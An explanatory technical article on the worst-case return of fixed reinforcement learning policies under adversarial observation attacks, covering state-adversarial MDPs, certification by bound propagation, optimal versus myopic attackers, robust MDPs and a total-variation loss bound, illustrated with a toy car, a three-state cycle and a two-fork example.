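# Worst-case return of a reinforcement learning policy under observation attacks, and why it depends on the environment's dynamics

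## What is an observation attack, and what does a per-step guarantee leave open?

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. The agent usually observes the world through sensors, such as a camera or a GPS receiver. An observation attack changes the readings the agent receives but not the world itself. An agent that normally drives a car well may therefore drive badly under attack.

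One measure of the danger is the lowest total reward that an attacker of limited strength can force on an agent. Researchers can often prove that small errors in a single input hardly change the output of the neural network that picks the actions. Such a proof is not enough to determine the total reward, which also depends on how the environment responds to each action.

### The decision process

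The standard model of the agent's situation is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function R, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and dynamics p(s′|s, a), which give the probability that the environment moves to state s′ after the agent takes action a in state s. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the environment reached that state. A policy π assigns to each state a probability distribution over actions, written π(a|s). A deterministic policy always picks the same action in the same state.

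*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes a car that locates itself by GPS and crashes into a wall because its reading is slightly off. A simplified version of that car, with invented numbers, is enough to define the terms. The state s is the car's distance in metres from the centre of the road, positive to the right. The action a is the sideways shift over the next step, so the dynamics are s′ = s + a until the car passes the edge of the road, hits a wall and stays there. The policy π(s) = −0.5s steers the car halfway back to the centre at each step. The car earns a reward of 1 for every step that begins on the road, and nothing after a crash.

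The return of a run is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards counting for less: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. With γ = 0.9, a car that stays on the road forever collects 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which comes to 10. The value function V_π(s) is the expected return when the agent starts in state s and follows π. It obeys a recursion, the Bellman equation:

V_π(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) Σₛ′ p(s′|s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV_π(s′)]

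In words, the value of a state is the expected sum of the next reward and the discounted value of the next state. For the car, V = 1 + 0.9V, so V = 10 again. This is the nominal return, the expected return when nobody tampers with the observations. The formula depends on the dynamics p, which can't be determined from π alone.

### The attacker

At every step, the attacker reads the true state s and gives the agent an observation ν(s) instead. The agent draws its action a from π(·|ν(s)). The environment then moves from the true state s to s′ with probability p(s′|s, a). Zhang and colleagues named an MDP with such an attacker a state-adversarial MDP, or SA-MDP.

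Suppose the car is in the centre of the road and the attacker reports it 0.3 metres to the left, so that ν(0) = −0.3. The policy steers 0.15 metres to the right, which moves the car from 0 to 0.15. If the report had been true, the car would have moved from −0.3 to −0.15. On the next step, the attacker reports a false position in place of the new true one, 0.15, and the process repeats.

The attack therefore does damage only through the actions the agent chooses. Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng (2026) stress this point in *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, and add that the attacker is better informed than the agent because it knows the true state. In their strongest attacks, it also has the agent's learned estimates of how good each action is.

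If the attacker could show any observation, the problem would be trivial, so the model restricts ν(s) to a perturbation set B(s), the observations the attacker may show when the true state is s. Usually B(s) is a ball around s whose radius ε is the per-step budget. In the most common version, the ℓ∞ ball, each coordinate of the observation may shift by up to ε. For the car, ε = 0.3 gives B(s) = [s − 0.3, s + 0.3]. For Atari games, Zhang and colleagues set ε to 1/255 of the pixel range, about one brightness level in an ordinary image. The budget renews in full at each step, however much the attacker used before.

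Using a single ε for all states and coordinates is convenient but rather crude. Chen, Liu and Katz (2026), in *Beyond L∞-Norm Sets*, object that a robot about to fall is more sensitive to a wrong reading than one standing firmly, and that coordinates differ in physical meaning, so a shift of 0.1 in height is not equivalent to a shift of 0.1 in angular velocity. They propose a budget that varies with the state and the coordinate. Any guarantee also covers only observations within B(s), and an attacker who alters a camera image in a plausible way may produce one outside it.

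The worst-case return of a fixed policy is the lowest expected return that any attacker confined to B(s) can force on it. Finding the worst such attacker is a decision problem over the true environment, because a false reading that does little harm now may lead to a crash three steps later.

### Other things an attacker could change

The survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists five targets for attacks on an agent: the environment, observations, rewards, actions and the policy. A guarantee against one kind of attack does not necessarily hold against another.

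An observation attack leaves the road, the tyres and the rewards unchanged. In an attack on actions, the car receives its true position and chooses the right correction, but the attacker alters the command on its way to the wheels. Tampering with rewards does harm mainly during training, when it teaches the agent the wrong goal, because a finished policy like the car's takes no rewards as input. An attack on the dynamics changes the road. Theorists study this threat as the robust MDP, in which the agent receives the true state but the transition probabilities are the most harmful ones in an allowed set. Zhang and colleagues consider the robust MDP the better model for changes in physical parameters such as mass or length.

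Observation attacks also differ from ordinary sensor noise. The partially observable MDP, the usual model for an agent with imperfect sensors, draws each observation from a fixed probability distribution. Random GPS errors to the left and right would tend to cancel over a long drive, but an attacker can shift the reading the same way every time, or wait to shift it until the car reaches a bend.

### Bounds on the network, one state at a time

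When observations are continuous, B(s) contains infinitely many points, so an evaluator can't run a neural network on each one. Bound propagation instead computes bounds on the network's outputs that hold for the whole set. A typical network is a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds constants, and applies a simple nonlinear function, often the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

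*Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (Le, Duong and colleagues, 2026) applies the technique to networks that decode radio signals, but the steps are the same for a policy. The simplest form, interval bound propagation, starts with a lower and an upper limit for each input. To find the lowest value a weighted sum can take, the evaluator multiplies each positive weight by the lower limit of its input and each negative weight by the upper limit, then adds the results. Swapping the lower and upper limits gives the highest value. The ReLU function never decreases as its input grows, so applying it to both limits gives the limits for the next layer's inputs. The evaluator repeats these steps for each layer until it reaches the output.

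The car's steering rule can be written as a network with two hidden units, ReLU(s) and ReLU(−s), and an output of −0.5 ReLU(s) + 0.5 ReLU(−s). At the centre of the road, the input interval is [−0.3, 0.3], so each hidden unit lies in [0, 0.3] and the output lies in [−0.15, 0.15]. This is a per-step certificate, a proof that at this state no allowed false reading changes the steering by more than 15 centimetres.

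Interval propagation can give bounds wider than the true range of outputs. If the output layer computed 0.5 ReLU(s) + 0.5 ReLU(−s), which is half the absolute value of s, the true outputs would run from 0 to 0.15. Interval propagation would give 0 to 0.3, because it bounds the two hidden units separately and does not account for the fact that they cannot both be positive. The excess grows from layer to layer, and Le and colleagues note that the bounds often become vacuous on deep networks. Linear relaxation gives tighter bounds but takes more computation. It bounds each unit between two linear functions of the original input, which preserves some of the dependence between units.

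Both methods compute a range that always contains the true one. A successful check is therefore a proof, but a failed check is inconclusive, because the property may well still hold. Other verifiers, such as those that split the problem into cases, determine whether it holds if they have enough time.

What a certificate guarantees depends on the type of action. If the agent scores a few discrete actions and takes the best, the evaluator bounds each other action's score minus the score of the currently chosen action. If none of these differences can exceed zero anywhere in B(s), the action provably stays the same. For continuous actions such as steering, some change is almost unavoidable, so the certificate gives an upper limit on its size. For policies that choose at random, the evaluator compares two probability distributions, commonly using the total variation distance, which is the largest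 difference in probability that the two distributions give to the same event.

### From one step to a whole run

Each of these guarantees covers only one state. They extend to a whole run if the agent has discrete actions and the evaluator certifies that the attack cannot change any action along it. The attacked run is then identical to the clean run, including its rewards. Zhang and colleagues note this but explain why it rarely helps. A new random start can lead through states that nobody has certified. Where certification fails, the evaluator has to follow a separate branch for each action the attacker might induce. With m possible actions at each of n uncertified steps, there are up to mⁿ branches (their paper swaps the base and the exponent), or about 3.5 billion for three actions and twenty steps.

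With continuous actions there is no such case. Suppose the car starts in the centre of a road with a metre of clearance on each side, and the attacker always reports it 30 centimetres too far left. The car drifts 15 centimetres from the centre, then 22.5, and approaches 30, where the pull back to the centre cancels the push from the false reports. It never touches a wall, and its return is still 10. On a bridge with 20 centimetres of clearance, the same network with the same certificate hits the railing at the end of the second step, for a return of 1 + 0.9 = 1.9. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) uses a narrow bridge to make a similar point about training. An agent can recover from very strong perturbations where many nearby states have similar futures, but the same perturbations make crossing the bridge virtually impossible.

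An evaluator would like a trajectory-level guarantee, meaning a proven lower bound on return, or on safety, over a whole run under attack. *CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) defines two kinds of certificate. One gives a radius within which no perturbation changes the action at a given state. The other gives a lower bound on cumulative reward that holds even if the attacker perturbs every observation. The first guarantee falls far short of the second. According to *Certifiably Robust Reinforcement Learning through Model-Based Abstract Interpretation* (Yang, Anderson and Chaudhuri, 2023), some earlier certificates covered only a one-shot interaction between policy and environment, whereas a guarantee for an episode has to account for repeated interactions between policy, environment and attacker, in which mistakes can cascade. That requires information about the environment, and evaluators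 differ greatly in how much of it they have.

### Five levels of environment access

Assume that the evaluator always holds the policy network and has settled on a set B(s). What varies is the access to the environment.

| Level | What the evaluator has | In the case of the car |
|---|---|---|
| None | The policy network only | The steering rule, with no idea where the walls are |
| Logged data | A fixed record of states, actions, rewards and next states | Last year's trips, perhaps with another driver |
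| Sampled runs | Fresh runs of the policy from the usual starting states, with or without false observations | Test drives from the depot |
| Resettable simulator | Sampled runs, plus restarts from a chosen state | A driving simulator with save points |
| Full model | The transition probabilities and rewards themselves | The rule s′ = s + a and the position of the walls |

Most of this ladder comes from research on how much data an agent needs to learn. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) organises the subject around logged data, live interaction and simulators that answer any query. It attributes the difficulty of using logged data to limited coverage and to a mismatch between the policy that produced the data and the policy in question. An attack is likely to worsen this mismatch, because the attacker steers the agent towards actions that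 a sensible driver would rarely have taken when the logs were recorded.

Gene Li's thesis, *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025), distinguishes a local simulator, which can return only to states reached in an earlier run, from the stronger generative model, which can sample a next state and reward for any state and action. *Sample Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning via Local Planning* (2023) notes that local access is often easy to arrange, since it only requires saving a checkpoint of the simulator's state.

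Each level mostly includes the weaker ones. An evaluator with a full model can build a simulator from it, a simulator can produce ordinary runs, and anyone who can run the policy can keep a log. The exception is a log from another source, which may contain states that the policy's own runs rarely visit.

Even a generative model returns only samples, so an evaluator who relies on it has to estimate the probabilities behind them. A full model gives the evaluator those probabilities directly. *The Power of Resets in Online Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes planning in a known model as a purely computational problem. When the state space is too large to enumerate, though, the evaluator may still draw samples from the model.

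## Why is finding the worst attack a decision problem over the true environment?

Once training ends and the policy is fixed, the agent is part of the environment from the attacker's point of view. Zhang and colleagues used this idea to prove that the worst attack is the optimal policy of an ordinary MDP. That MDP includes the true dynamics and rewards as well as the agent's network.

### The attacker's MDP

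Suppose the evaluator knows the attack, a function ν that gives the false observation for each true state. In state s, the agent then acts exactly as an unattacked agent with the policy π(·|ν(s)) would. The evaluator can therefore treat the policy and the attack as a single policy and compute its value with the ordinary Bellman equation, which is no harder than evaluating the policy without an attack.

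Evaluating every attack to find the worst one is infeasible, because an environment with 100 states and ten allowed observations in each has 10¹⁰⁰ deterministic attacks. The alternative is to model the attacker's problem as an MDP and apply known results about MDPs.

The states of the attacker's MDP are the true states of the environment. In state s, the attacker's available actions are the observations ŝ in B(s). The transition probabilities are

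p̂(s′|s, ŝ) = Σₐ π(a|ŝ) p(s′|s, a)

The sum runs over all actions because the attacker chooses only the observation, not the action the agent draws. The car's steering involves no chance, so p̂ puts all its probability on one next position. For example, if the attacker shows −0.3 when the car is at the centre of the road, the car moves to 0.15.

The attacker's reward is the agent's reward with the sign reversed. The expected reward for showing ŝ in state s is

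r̂(s, ŝ) = −Σₐ π(a|ŝ) Σₛ′ p(s′|s, a) R(s, a, s′)

The discount factor γ stays the same. With these definitions, the value of any attack in the attacker's MDP is the negative of the agent's expected return under that attack, so maximising the attacker's value minimises the agent's expected return.

Zhang and colleagues enforce the limit on the attacker with a penalty. The attacker may show any state, but the penalty for showing one outside B(s) is too large for any later gain to offset, so an optimal attacker never leaves B(s).

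A simpler approach is to let the attacker choose only from the observations in B(s), as Russo and Proutiere had already done in *Optimal Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2019). Their "attack MDP" has the same transition formula, with a ball of radius ε as the perturbation set. They also allow the attacker other goals, such as making a control system waste energy by rewarding the attacker with the square of the agent's action. The name SA-MDP and the more detailed theory come from Zhang and colleagues, but the central construction had appeared by July 2019.

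### The Bellman equation for the worst case

Let Ṽ(s) be the worst-case return of a run that starts in state s. It satisfies

Ṽ(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a|ŝ) Σₛ′ p(s′|s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γṼ(s′)]

This is the Bellman equation from the previous section with two changes. The policy receives ŝ instead of s, and the attacker picks the ŝ that minimizes the whole expression.

The false observation appears only inside π, while the dynamics p and the reward R both take the true state s. The network and the perturbation set therefore determine which action distributions the attacker can choose from, and p and R determine how much return the agent loses under each one. The dynamics also enter through Ṽ(s′), which depends on everything that can happen later in the run. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) makes the same distinction, noting that the effect of a changed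 observation on the agent's value depends on both the network and the environment, but the effect of a changed action distribution depends only on the environment.

An attack tends to be weak if it shows the policy the observation that would be the worst state to be in, rather than the one that leads to the worst action in the true state. Suppose the car is on the bridge with 20 centimetres of clearance on each side, 15 centimetres to the right of the centre. The most alarming reading the attacker may show puts it 45 centimetres to the right, past the railing. The car responds by steering 22.5 centimetres to the left, which is safe. A reading of 15 centimetres to the left looks no worse than the truth, but it makes the car steer 7.5 centimetres to the right and hit the railing. Zhang and colleagues describe an attack that looks for the worst-looking state, and report that it typically does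 not work very well, because an action that suits a bad state need not be a bad action in the true one.

The bridge can be solved by hand. From a true position s, readings that are off by up to 30 centimetres let the attacker move the car anywhere between 0.5s − 0.15 and 0.5s + 0.15. If the car is more than 10 centimetres from the centre, the attacker can push it over the railing on this step, so it collects only the current reward and Ṽ = 1. If it is closer than that, the attacker can't cause a crash yet but can push it out of the inner zone, so Ṽ = 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9. The steady leftward misreport from the previous section also gave a return of 1.9, so it was the worst possible attack on a car that starts in the centre. On the road with a metre of clearance, no sequence of allowed readings takes the car past 65 centimetres after its first step, so Ṽ = 10 everywhere.

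### Why the equation has exactly one solution

Ṽ appears on both sides of the equation, so it isn't obvious that a solution exists or is unique. Let L be the operator that takes any guess V at the values and returns the right-hand side of the equation computed with V. A solution is a guess that L leaves unchanged.

Take two guesses, U and W, and let ŝ be the observation that minimises the right-hand side for W in state s. The attacker could show the same ŝ under the guess U, so (LU)(s) is at most the right-hand side for U at ŝ. Now subtract (LW)(s). Both expressions involve the same observation and the same true state, so the rewards cancel and only the future values remain:

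(LU)(s) − (LW)(s) ≤ γ Σₐ π(a|ŝ) Σₛ′ p(s′|s, a) [U(s′) − W(s′)] ≤ γ max |U − W|

The last step holds because a weighted average cannot exceed the largest number in it. Swapping U and W gives the same bound in the other direction. Each application of L therefore multiplies the largest gap between two guesses by at most γ, which makes L a contraction. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, L has exactly one fixed point, and applying L repeatedly approaches it from any starting guess. The error falls by a factor of 100 within 44 applications when γ = 0.9, and within 459 when γ = 0.99.

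Standard MDP theory implies that a single attack is worst from every starting state, at least when the sets of states and observations are finite. (Infinite sets need regularity conditions, for example that the attacker can attain the minimum over B(s).) This attack can be deterministic, because choosing observations at random only averages their effects, and an average is never lower than its lowest member.

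The worst attacker needs no memory either. The agent's policy is memoryless, and what happens next in the environment depends only on its current state and the action, so the past affects the future only through the true state. Zhang and colleagues assume a memoryless attacker and leave attackers with memory to future work. Against a memoryless policy, this assumption doesn't weaken the worst attack, because in a finite discounted MDP no strategy that uses history beats the best memoryless one. The argument relies on the attack budget renewing at each step. An attacker allowed only ten false readings per run would have to track how many were left, and that number would become part of the state.

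The worst attack is still not easy to find in practice. Sun and colleagues note that finding it is as difficult as finding an optimal policy in a reinforcement learning problem.

### A three-state example

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the theory with an environment of three states, S₁, S₂ and S₃, arranged in a circle. In each state the agent can stay or move on to the next one. (Their printed list of transitions conflicts with their rewards and values, but reading the two actions as "stay" and "move on" removes the conflict.) The agent gets a reward of 1 for moving on from S₁, staying in S₂ or staying in S₃, and 0 otherwise. The discount factor is 0.99, and the attacker may show the agent any of the three states at any time.

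Without an attacker, the best policy is to move on from S₁ and stay in the other two states. It earns 1 at every step, so its nominal return is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 from any starting state.

The attacker can reverse all of these choices. In S₁ it shows S₂, so the agent stays and earns nothing. In S₂ and S₃ it shows S₁, so the agent moves on and earns nothing. The return is 0 from any starting state, and no attack could make it lower because no reward is negative.

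Applying the Bellman operator repeatedly leads to the same answer, even starting from the nominal values, a guess of 100 in every state. In each state the attacker can induce an action with no immediate reward, so the first round lowers the guess to 0.99 × 100 = 99. The second round gives 98.01, and the guess keeps shrinking by 1% per round towards 0.

An agent that ignores its observation and flips a coin between staying and moving on earns 1 with probability one half in every state, so its expected return is 0.5/(1 − 0.99) = 50. All the observations in B(s) lead to the same action distribution, so the minimum in the Bellman equation is taken over a single value and the attacker cannot lower the return.

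| Policy | Nominal return from S₁, S₂, S₃ | Worst-case return from S₁, S₂, S₃ |
|---|---|---|
| Move on from S₁, stay in S₂ and S₃ | 100, 100, 100 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Flip a coin in every state | 50, 50, 50 | 50, 50, 50 |
| Always stay | 0, 100, 100 | 0, 100, 100 |
| Always move on | 33.67, 33.00, 33.33 | 33.67, 33.00, 33.33 |

Six of the eight deterministic policies in this environment stay in at least one state and move on in at least one other. Under attack, the return of all six falls to 0, because the attacker can always show a state that triggers the unrewarded action. The example is extreme in letting the attacker show any state, but it shows that nominal return is a poor guide to worst-case return. No policy is best from all three starting states, which may make a defence harder to design.

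### Attackers that look one step ahead

Many attackers don't plan ahead. At each step they look for the false observation that does the most harm by some simple measure, such as making the agent's preferred action as unlikely as possible. Sun and colleagues call these attacks myopic and describe a case in which a myopic attacker only stops the agent from taking its best action, while the strongest attacker leads it step by step into a trap.

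One of their proofs uses a small environment with two forks, to which we add example numbers here. At the first fork, the right branch ends immediately with a reward of 5, and the left branch leads to the second fork. There, one branch ends with a reward of 10 and the other with 0. The agent turns left at the first fork with probability 0.8 and takes the better branch at the second with probability 0.8. Without discounting, reaching the second fork is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, so the nominal return is 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 5 = 7.4.

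Suppose that false observations can shift the agent's probabilities by up to 0.2 at the first fork and up to 0.5 at the second. At the second fork, any sensible attacker lowers the chance of the good branch from 0.8 to 0.3, so that reaching this fork is now worth only 3. The attackers differ over the first fork:

| What the attacker does at the first fork | Probability of turning left | Expected return |
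|---|---|---|
| Makes the agent's best action less likely | 0.6 | 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 5 = 3.8 |
| Leaves the observation alone | 0.8 | 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 5 = 3.4 |
| Plans ahead and makes the left turn more likely | 1.0 | 3.0 |

The myopic attacker does worse here than an attacker who does not attack at the first step. Its first attack steers the agent off its preferred route, so the agent avoids a later attack that would have reduced its return more.

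An attacker that uses long-term values can still make the wrong choice, because these values normally describe a future without attacks. Agents trained by Q-learning estimate the total future reward Q(s, a) after taking action a in state s, and several published attacks push the agent towards the action with the lowest estimate. At the first fork the estimates are 8 for left and 5 for right, so the attacker again pushes the agent to the right. Under attack the values are 3 and 5, and the same comparison would correctly send the agent left. Russo and Proutiere criticise earlier attacks for relying on the unattacked policy or its Q-function, and regard them as first-order approximations of an optimal attack. An attacker that already has Ṽ needs to look only one step ahead, but computing Ṽ requires solving the whole problem.

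Another type of attack ignores values and changes the agent's action distribution as much as possible. Zhang and colleagues propose one such attack. At the first fork, moving the probability of a left turn from 0.8 to 0.6 and moving it to 1.0 are equally large changes, so the attack does not favor the harmful one.

Sun and colleagues sort the existing heuristics into four types and prove that each can miss the worst case in some environment. One-step attacks often reduce an agent's return a good deal, but surviving them proves little about the worst case. The return under any particular attack is an upper bound on the worst-case return, and a one-step attack may leave that bound well above the true value. Researchers train attackers with reinforcement learning largely to reduce this gap.

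### Other points of attack, and agents with memory

*Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) extends the construction to an attacker who can interfere anywhere in the exchange between agent and environment. This attacker can alter observations, move the environment to a different state, replace the agent's action, change the reward the agent receives, or do several of these at once.

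To keep the problem an MDP, they split each time step into four stages, in which the attacker sees and may change first the new state, then the observation, the action and finally the reward. The state of their "meta-MDP" includes a record of what has happened so far in the current step, which the attacker no longer needs once the next step begins. Because each step has four stages, the discount factor per stage is the fourth root of γ. The attacker receives its own reward only at the last stage. That reward can be minus the agent's reward, or it can be 1 whenever the agent does what the attacker wants. Any of the four kinds of attack can be switched off by making "change nothing" the attacker's only option at that stage. If only observation attacks remain, the meta-MDP is equivalent to the attacker's MDP of Zhang and colleagues when the agent would otherwise see the true state.

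The meta-MDP is only polynomially larger than the original environment, as long as there are finitely many possible rewards or the attacker can't alter them. Standard results on MDPs then apply. An attacker who knows the environment and the policy can compute an optimal attack in polynomial time. One who knows neither can still learn a near-optimal attack from a polynomial number of interactions, because attacking the agent as it runs in its environment is the same as taking steps in the meta-MDP. McMahan and colleagues say this also solves the certification problem posed in the CROP paper. In an environment small enough to plan in, an evaluator can replace CROP's lower bound on cumulative reward with the exact worst-case value.

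"Polynomial" here means polynomial in the number of states and observations, which can be enormous. There are more than 10²⁴⁰ possible images of 10 by 10 pixels with 256 brightness levels. McMahan and colleagues partly address this for linear environments, where the transition probabilities are products of feature vectors, so the difficulty of learning grows with the number of features instead of the number of states. The formula for p̂ destroys this structure by multiplying the policy by the dynamics, but the four-stage version preserves it because each stage involves only one of the two. However, the policy must be linear in the same sense, and deep networks generally aren't.

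The experiment compares three kinds of attack on a 10-by-10 grid. The agent has 20 steps to travel from one corner to the opposite one. It earns 1 for each step on which it enters or stays in the goal cell and loses 20 each time it enters a lava cell. Its optimal policy earns 3. The attacker can act only in two unmonitored regions near the other corners, but it can make any change there. The optimal observation attack tricked the agent into entering lava and reduced its return to −100. Replacing the agent's actions reduced the return to −160, while moving the agent itself reduced it only to 0.

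An attack on actions can always do at least as much damage as an observation attack at the same points, provided both are otherwise unrestricted. An observation attacker can only cause actions that the policy would choose for some observation, and an attacker who controls the actions directly can cause all of those too. The difference in damage depends on the policy and the environment.

The same paper covers agents that remember part of their history. Suppose the car steers by the average of its last two GPS readings. A false reading then affects two steering decisions, and the attacker may send one that does no harm now because it will do harm when averaged with the next. The attacker can no longer plan from the true position alone, so McMahan and colleagues add the agent's memory to the state of the meta-MDP. This memory contains the observations the agent received, including the false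 ones. With this larger state, the previous results hold, and the worst attack is still deterministic.

Tracking the agent's memory makes the decision problem larger. An agent that remembers its last five readings, with ten possible values for each, has 100,000 possible memories for every true state. The problem stays polynomial only if the policy's size is taken to be the size of a complete table from histories to action distributions. The guarantee is much less useful for a recurrent network, which stores its history as a list of real numbers, because the network is far more compact than such a table.

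### When the dynamics themselves are uncertain

Robust MDPs, the model for attacks on the dynamics, lead to a very similar problem. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, evaluates a fixed policy in this setting by means of what he calls an adversarial MDP. Its states are again those of the environment and its reward is again the agent's with the sign reversed. The adversary's action in state s, however, is a choice of transition probabilities P(s′|s, a) from a set 𝒫ₛ. The worst-case value satisfies

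v(s) = min over P in 𝒫ₛ of Σₐ π(a|s) Σₛ′ P(s′|s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γv(s′)]

This operator is also a contraction, and a single choice of transition probabilities is worst from every starting state. Unlike an observation attacker, who changes the policy's input under fixed dynamics, Grand-Clément's adversary changes the dynamics and cannot alter the policy's action.

For a fixed policy, one problem can sometimes stand in for the other. If rewards depend only on the states, an evaluator can treat each p̂(·|s, ŝ) as a possible set of dynamics and obtain an adversarial MDP with the same worst-case value. With its usual steering rule, the car under false readings of up to 30 centimetres behaves just like a car with correct readings in gusts that push it up to 15 centimetres sideways per step. But this equivalence holds only for that steering rule. On the narrow bridge, starting from the centre,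 other rules give quite different results:

| Steering rule | Worst-case return, false readings up to 30 cm | Worst-case return, gusts up to 15 cm |
|---|---|---|
| Halfway back to the centre, −0.5s | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| All the way back, −s | 1 | 10 |
| Straight on, 0 | 10 | 1.9 |

The set of dynamics that an observation attacker can produce depends on the policy, while the set in a robust MDP is fixed. A policy that does well against the worst dynamics may therefore do badly against the worst observations. For example, a car that steers all the way back corrects for every gust, but it also acts fully on every false reading, so an attacker can make it hit the railing on the first step. False readings can't mislead the car if it always drives straight on, but then two gusts blow it off the bridge.

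Grand-Clément's notes also identify an easily overlooked assumption in the attacker's MDP. His equation is valid if the adversary can choose the transitions out of each state independently of its choices in other states, a property called s-rectangularity. Without it, even evaluating a policy can be NP-hard, meaning no efficient general method is known. The proof shows that such a method would also solve a well-known hard problem, deciding whether a network has a closed route that visits every node exactly once.

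Observation attacks have the corresponding property because B(s) limits the attacker separately in each state. Some realistic faults don't have it. A GPS receiver with an unknown but constant bias produces the same error everywhere, so if one reading is 30 centimetres too far left, the next can't be too far right. The Bellman equation allows such switches, so for this kind of fault it still gives a valid lower bound on the return, but the true worst case may be less severe.

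## Why can the worst-case return not be read off the policy network?

An evaluator who has only the policy network can, in principle, work out which actions an attacker can cause in each state. But how much those actions reduce the return depends on the environment, as the previous section showed.

### What the network determines

For a deterministic policy, the inducible actions at a true state s are the actions π outputs for some observation in B(s). Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, write this set as A_adv(s) and use it to define a worst-case action value, Q̃(s, a). This is the expected return when the agent takes action a now and the attacker does its worst from the next step on:

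Q̃(s, a) = Σₛ′ p(s′|s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γ min over a′ in A_adv(s′) of Q̃(s′, a′)]

The equation no longer contains the false observations, and it depends on the network only through A_adv. Two policies with the same inducible actions in every state therefore have the same worst-case return, however much their nominal returns differ. This is why six of the eight deterministic policies in the three-state example had the same worst-case return.

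If the policy chooses actions at random, the attacker picks from a set of action distributions instead. Sun and colleagues combine these sets across states into the set of all policies that an allowed attack can turn the agent's policy into. Attacking the observations then amounts to choosing a policy from this set. An action distribution is often much simpler to describe than the false observation that produces it. For example, an Atari agent has at most 18 actions, so its action distribution is a list of at most 18 numbers, while its observation is an image.

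Sun and colleagues also prove that some worst attack always lies on the outer boundary of the set. If shifting the agent's probabilities in some direction lowers the return, the attacker does best to shift them as far as the budget allows. The network determines how far the attacker can shift them in each direction, but the environment determines which direction does the most harm. At the first fork in the previous section, the attacker could push the agent equally far either way, and the left turn was more harmful only because of the rewards beyond the fork.

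Even finding exactly which actions an attacker can make the policy network choose is hard. Bound propagation may include actions the attacker can't induce, and a search for harmful observations may miss actions the attacker can induce.

### Two machines, one policy

Even if an evaluator knows exactly which actions the attacker can induce, the worst-case return can take almost any value, as two hypothetical machines show.

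Each machine has a lamp and two buttons. At every step the lamp lights red or blue at random, and the colour indicates which button is correct. Pressing the correct button gives a reward of 1, and pressing the wrong one gives 0. A wrong press has no further effect on the plain machine, but on the fuse machine it blows a fuse, and every later reward is 0.

The same policy network operates both machines. With true observations it always presses the correct button, so its nominal return at γ = 0.99 is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 on either machine. The attacker can slightly alter the camera image of the lamp, and the most confusing image it is allowed to show makes the agent press the wrong button with probability 0.01.

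On the plain machine, the worst attack shows this image at every step. The agent then earns 0.99 per step on average, for a worst-case return of 0.99/(1 − 0.99) = 99. On the fuse machine, the agent collects its reward and keeps the machine running with probability 0.99, so the worst-case return satisfies

Ṽ = 0.99 × (1 + 0.99Ṽ)

which gives Ṽ = 0.99/0.0199, or about 49.7. The attack costs the agent 1 on one machine and 50.3 on the other.

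The network has the same weights in both cases and the same per-step certificates, because a certificate concerns only the network's outputs. Logs of the unattacked policy don't help either, since on both machines they show a lamp, a correct press and a reward of 1 at every step. No method that takes only the network and these logs as input can output 99 for one machine and 49.7 for the other, because its inputs are identical.

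An evaluator learns how much return a wrong action loses only if some agent takes that action. Real agents occasionally make mistakes without being attacked, and these mistakes help. If the policy pressed the wrong button once in 10,000 steps, a long enough log from the fuse machine would end with a blown fuse. Logs from an agent that made mistakes more often would contain this evidence much sooner.

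The same network had different worst-case returns when it drove the car on the wide road and on the narrow bridge. The machines are simple enough for us to compare their worst-case returns with the best guarantee that holds in every environment. The fuse machine's worst-case return equals that guarantee.

### A bound for every environment

The policy network does provide some guarantee. If an attack changes the agent's action distribution only slightly in every state, the loss of return is bounded, whatever the dynamics. Zhang and colleagues state such a bound in terms of the total variation distance between the action distributions with and without the attack.

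A short derivation starts from the performance difference lemma, which Kakade and Langford published in 2002. Let Q_π(s, a) be the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows π without interference. The advantage A_π(s, a) = Q_π(s, a) − V_π(s) is how much better that action is than the policy's average behaviour. For an attack ν, the lemma gives

loss = −1/(1 − γ) Σₛ d_ν(s) Σₐ π(a|ν(s)) A_π(s, a)

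Here the loss is the nominal return minus the return under attack, and d_ν(s) is the discounted share of time that the attacked run spends in s. The proof uses the definition of Q_π, which implies that the expected reward at step t of an attacked run is Q_π(sₜ, aₜ) minus γV_π(sₜ₊₁). Adding up the discounted rewards gives V_π(s₀) plus the discounted sum of the advantages. The total loss is therefore the discounted sum of the induced actions' shortfalls, each measured as if the attack stopped right after that action.

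Averaged over the unattacked policy, the advantages in a state are zero. The formula can therefore also be written as

loss = 1/(1 − γ) Σₛ d_ν(s) Σₐ [π(a|s) − π(a|ν(s))] Q_π(s, a)

Let q be the largest total variation distance that the attacker can cause in any state. The attacker can then move at most a share q of the probability from good actions to bad ones, so the inner sum is at most q times the gap between the highest and lowest action values in that state. If no reward exceeds max|R| in size, action values lie between −max|R|/(1 − γ) and max|R|/(1 − γ), so the gap is at most 2 max|R|/(1 − γ). Therefore

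loss ≤ 2 max|R| q/(1 − γ)²

Andam and colleagues give the same constant, 2 max|R|/(1 − γ)². Zhang and colleagues' original theorem had 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] max|R|, which is slightly too small. Andam and colleagues trace the mistake, which they call minor, to a missing factor of 1/(1 − γ) in one term of the proof. With γ = 0.99 and rewards of size at most 1, the correction raises the constant only from 19,802 to 20,000.

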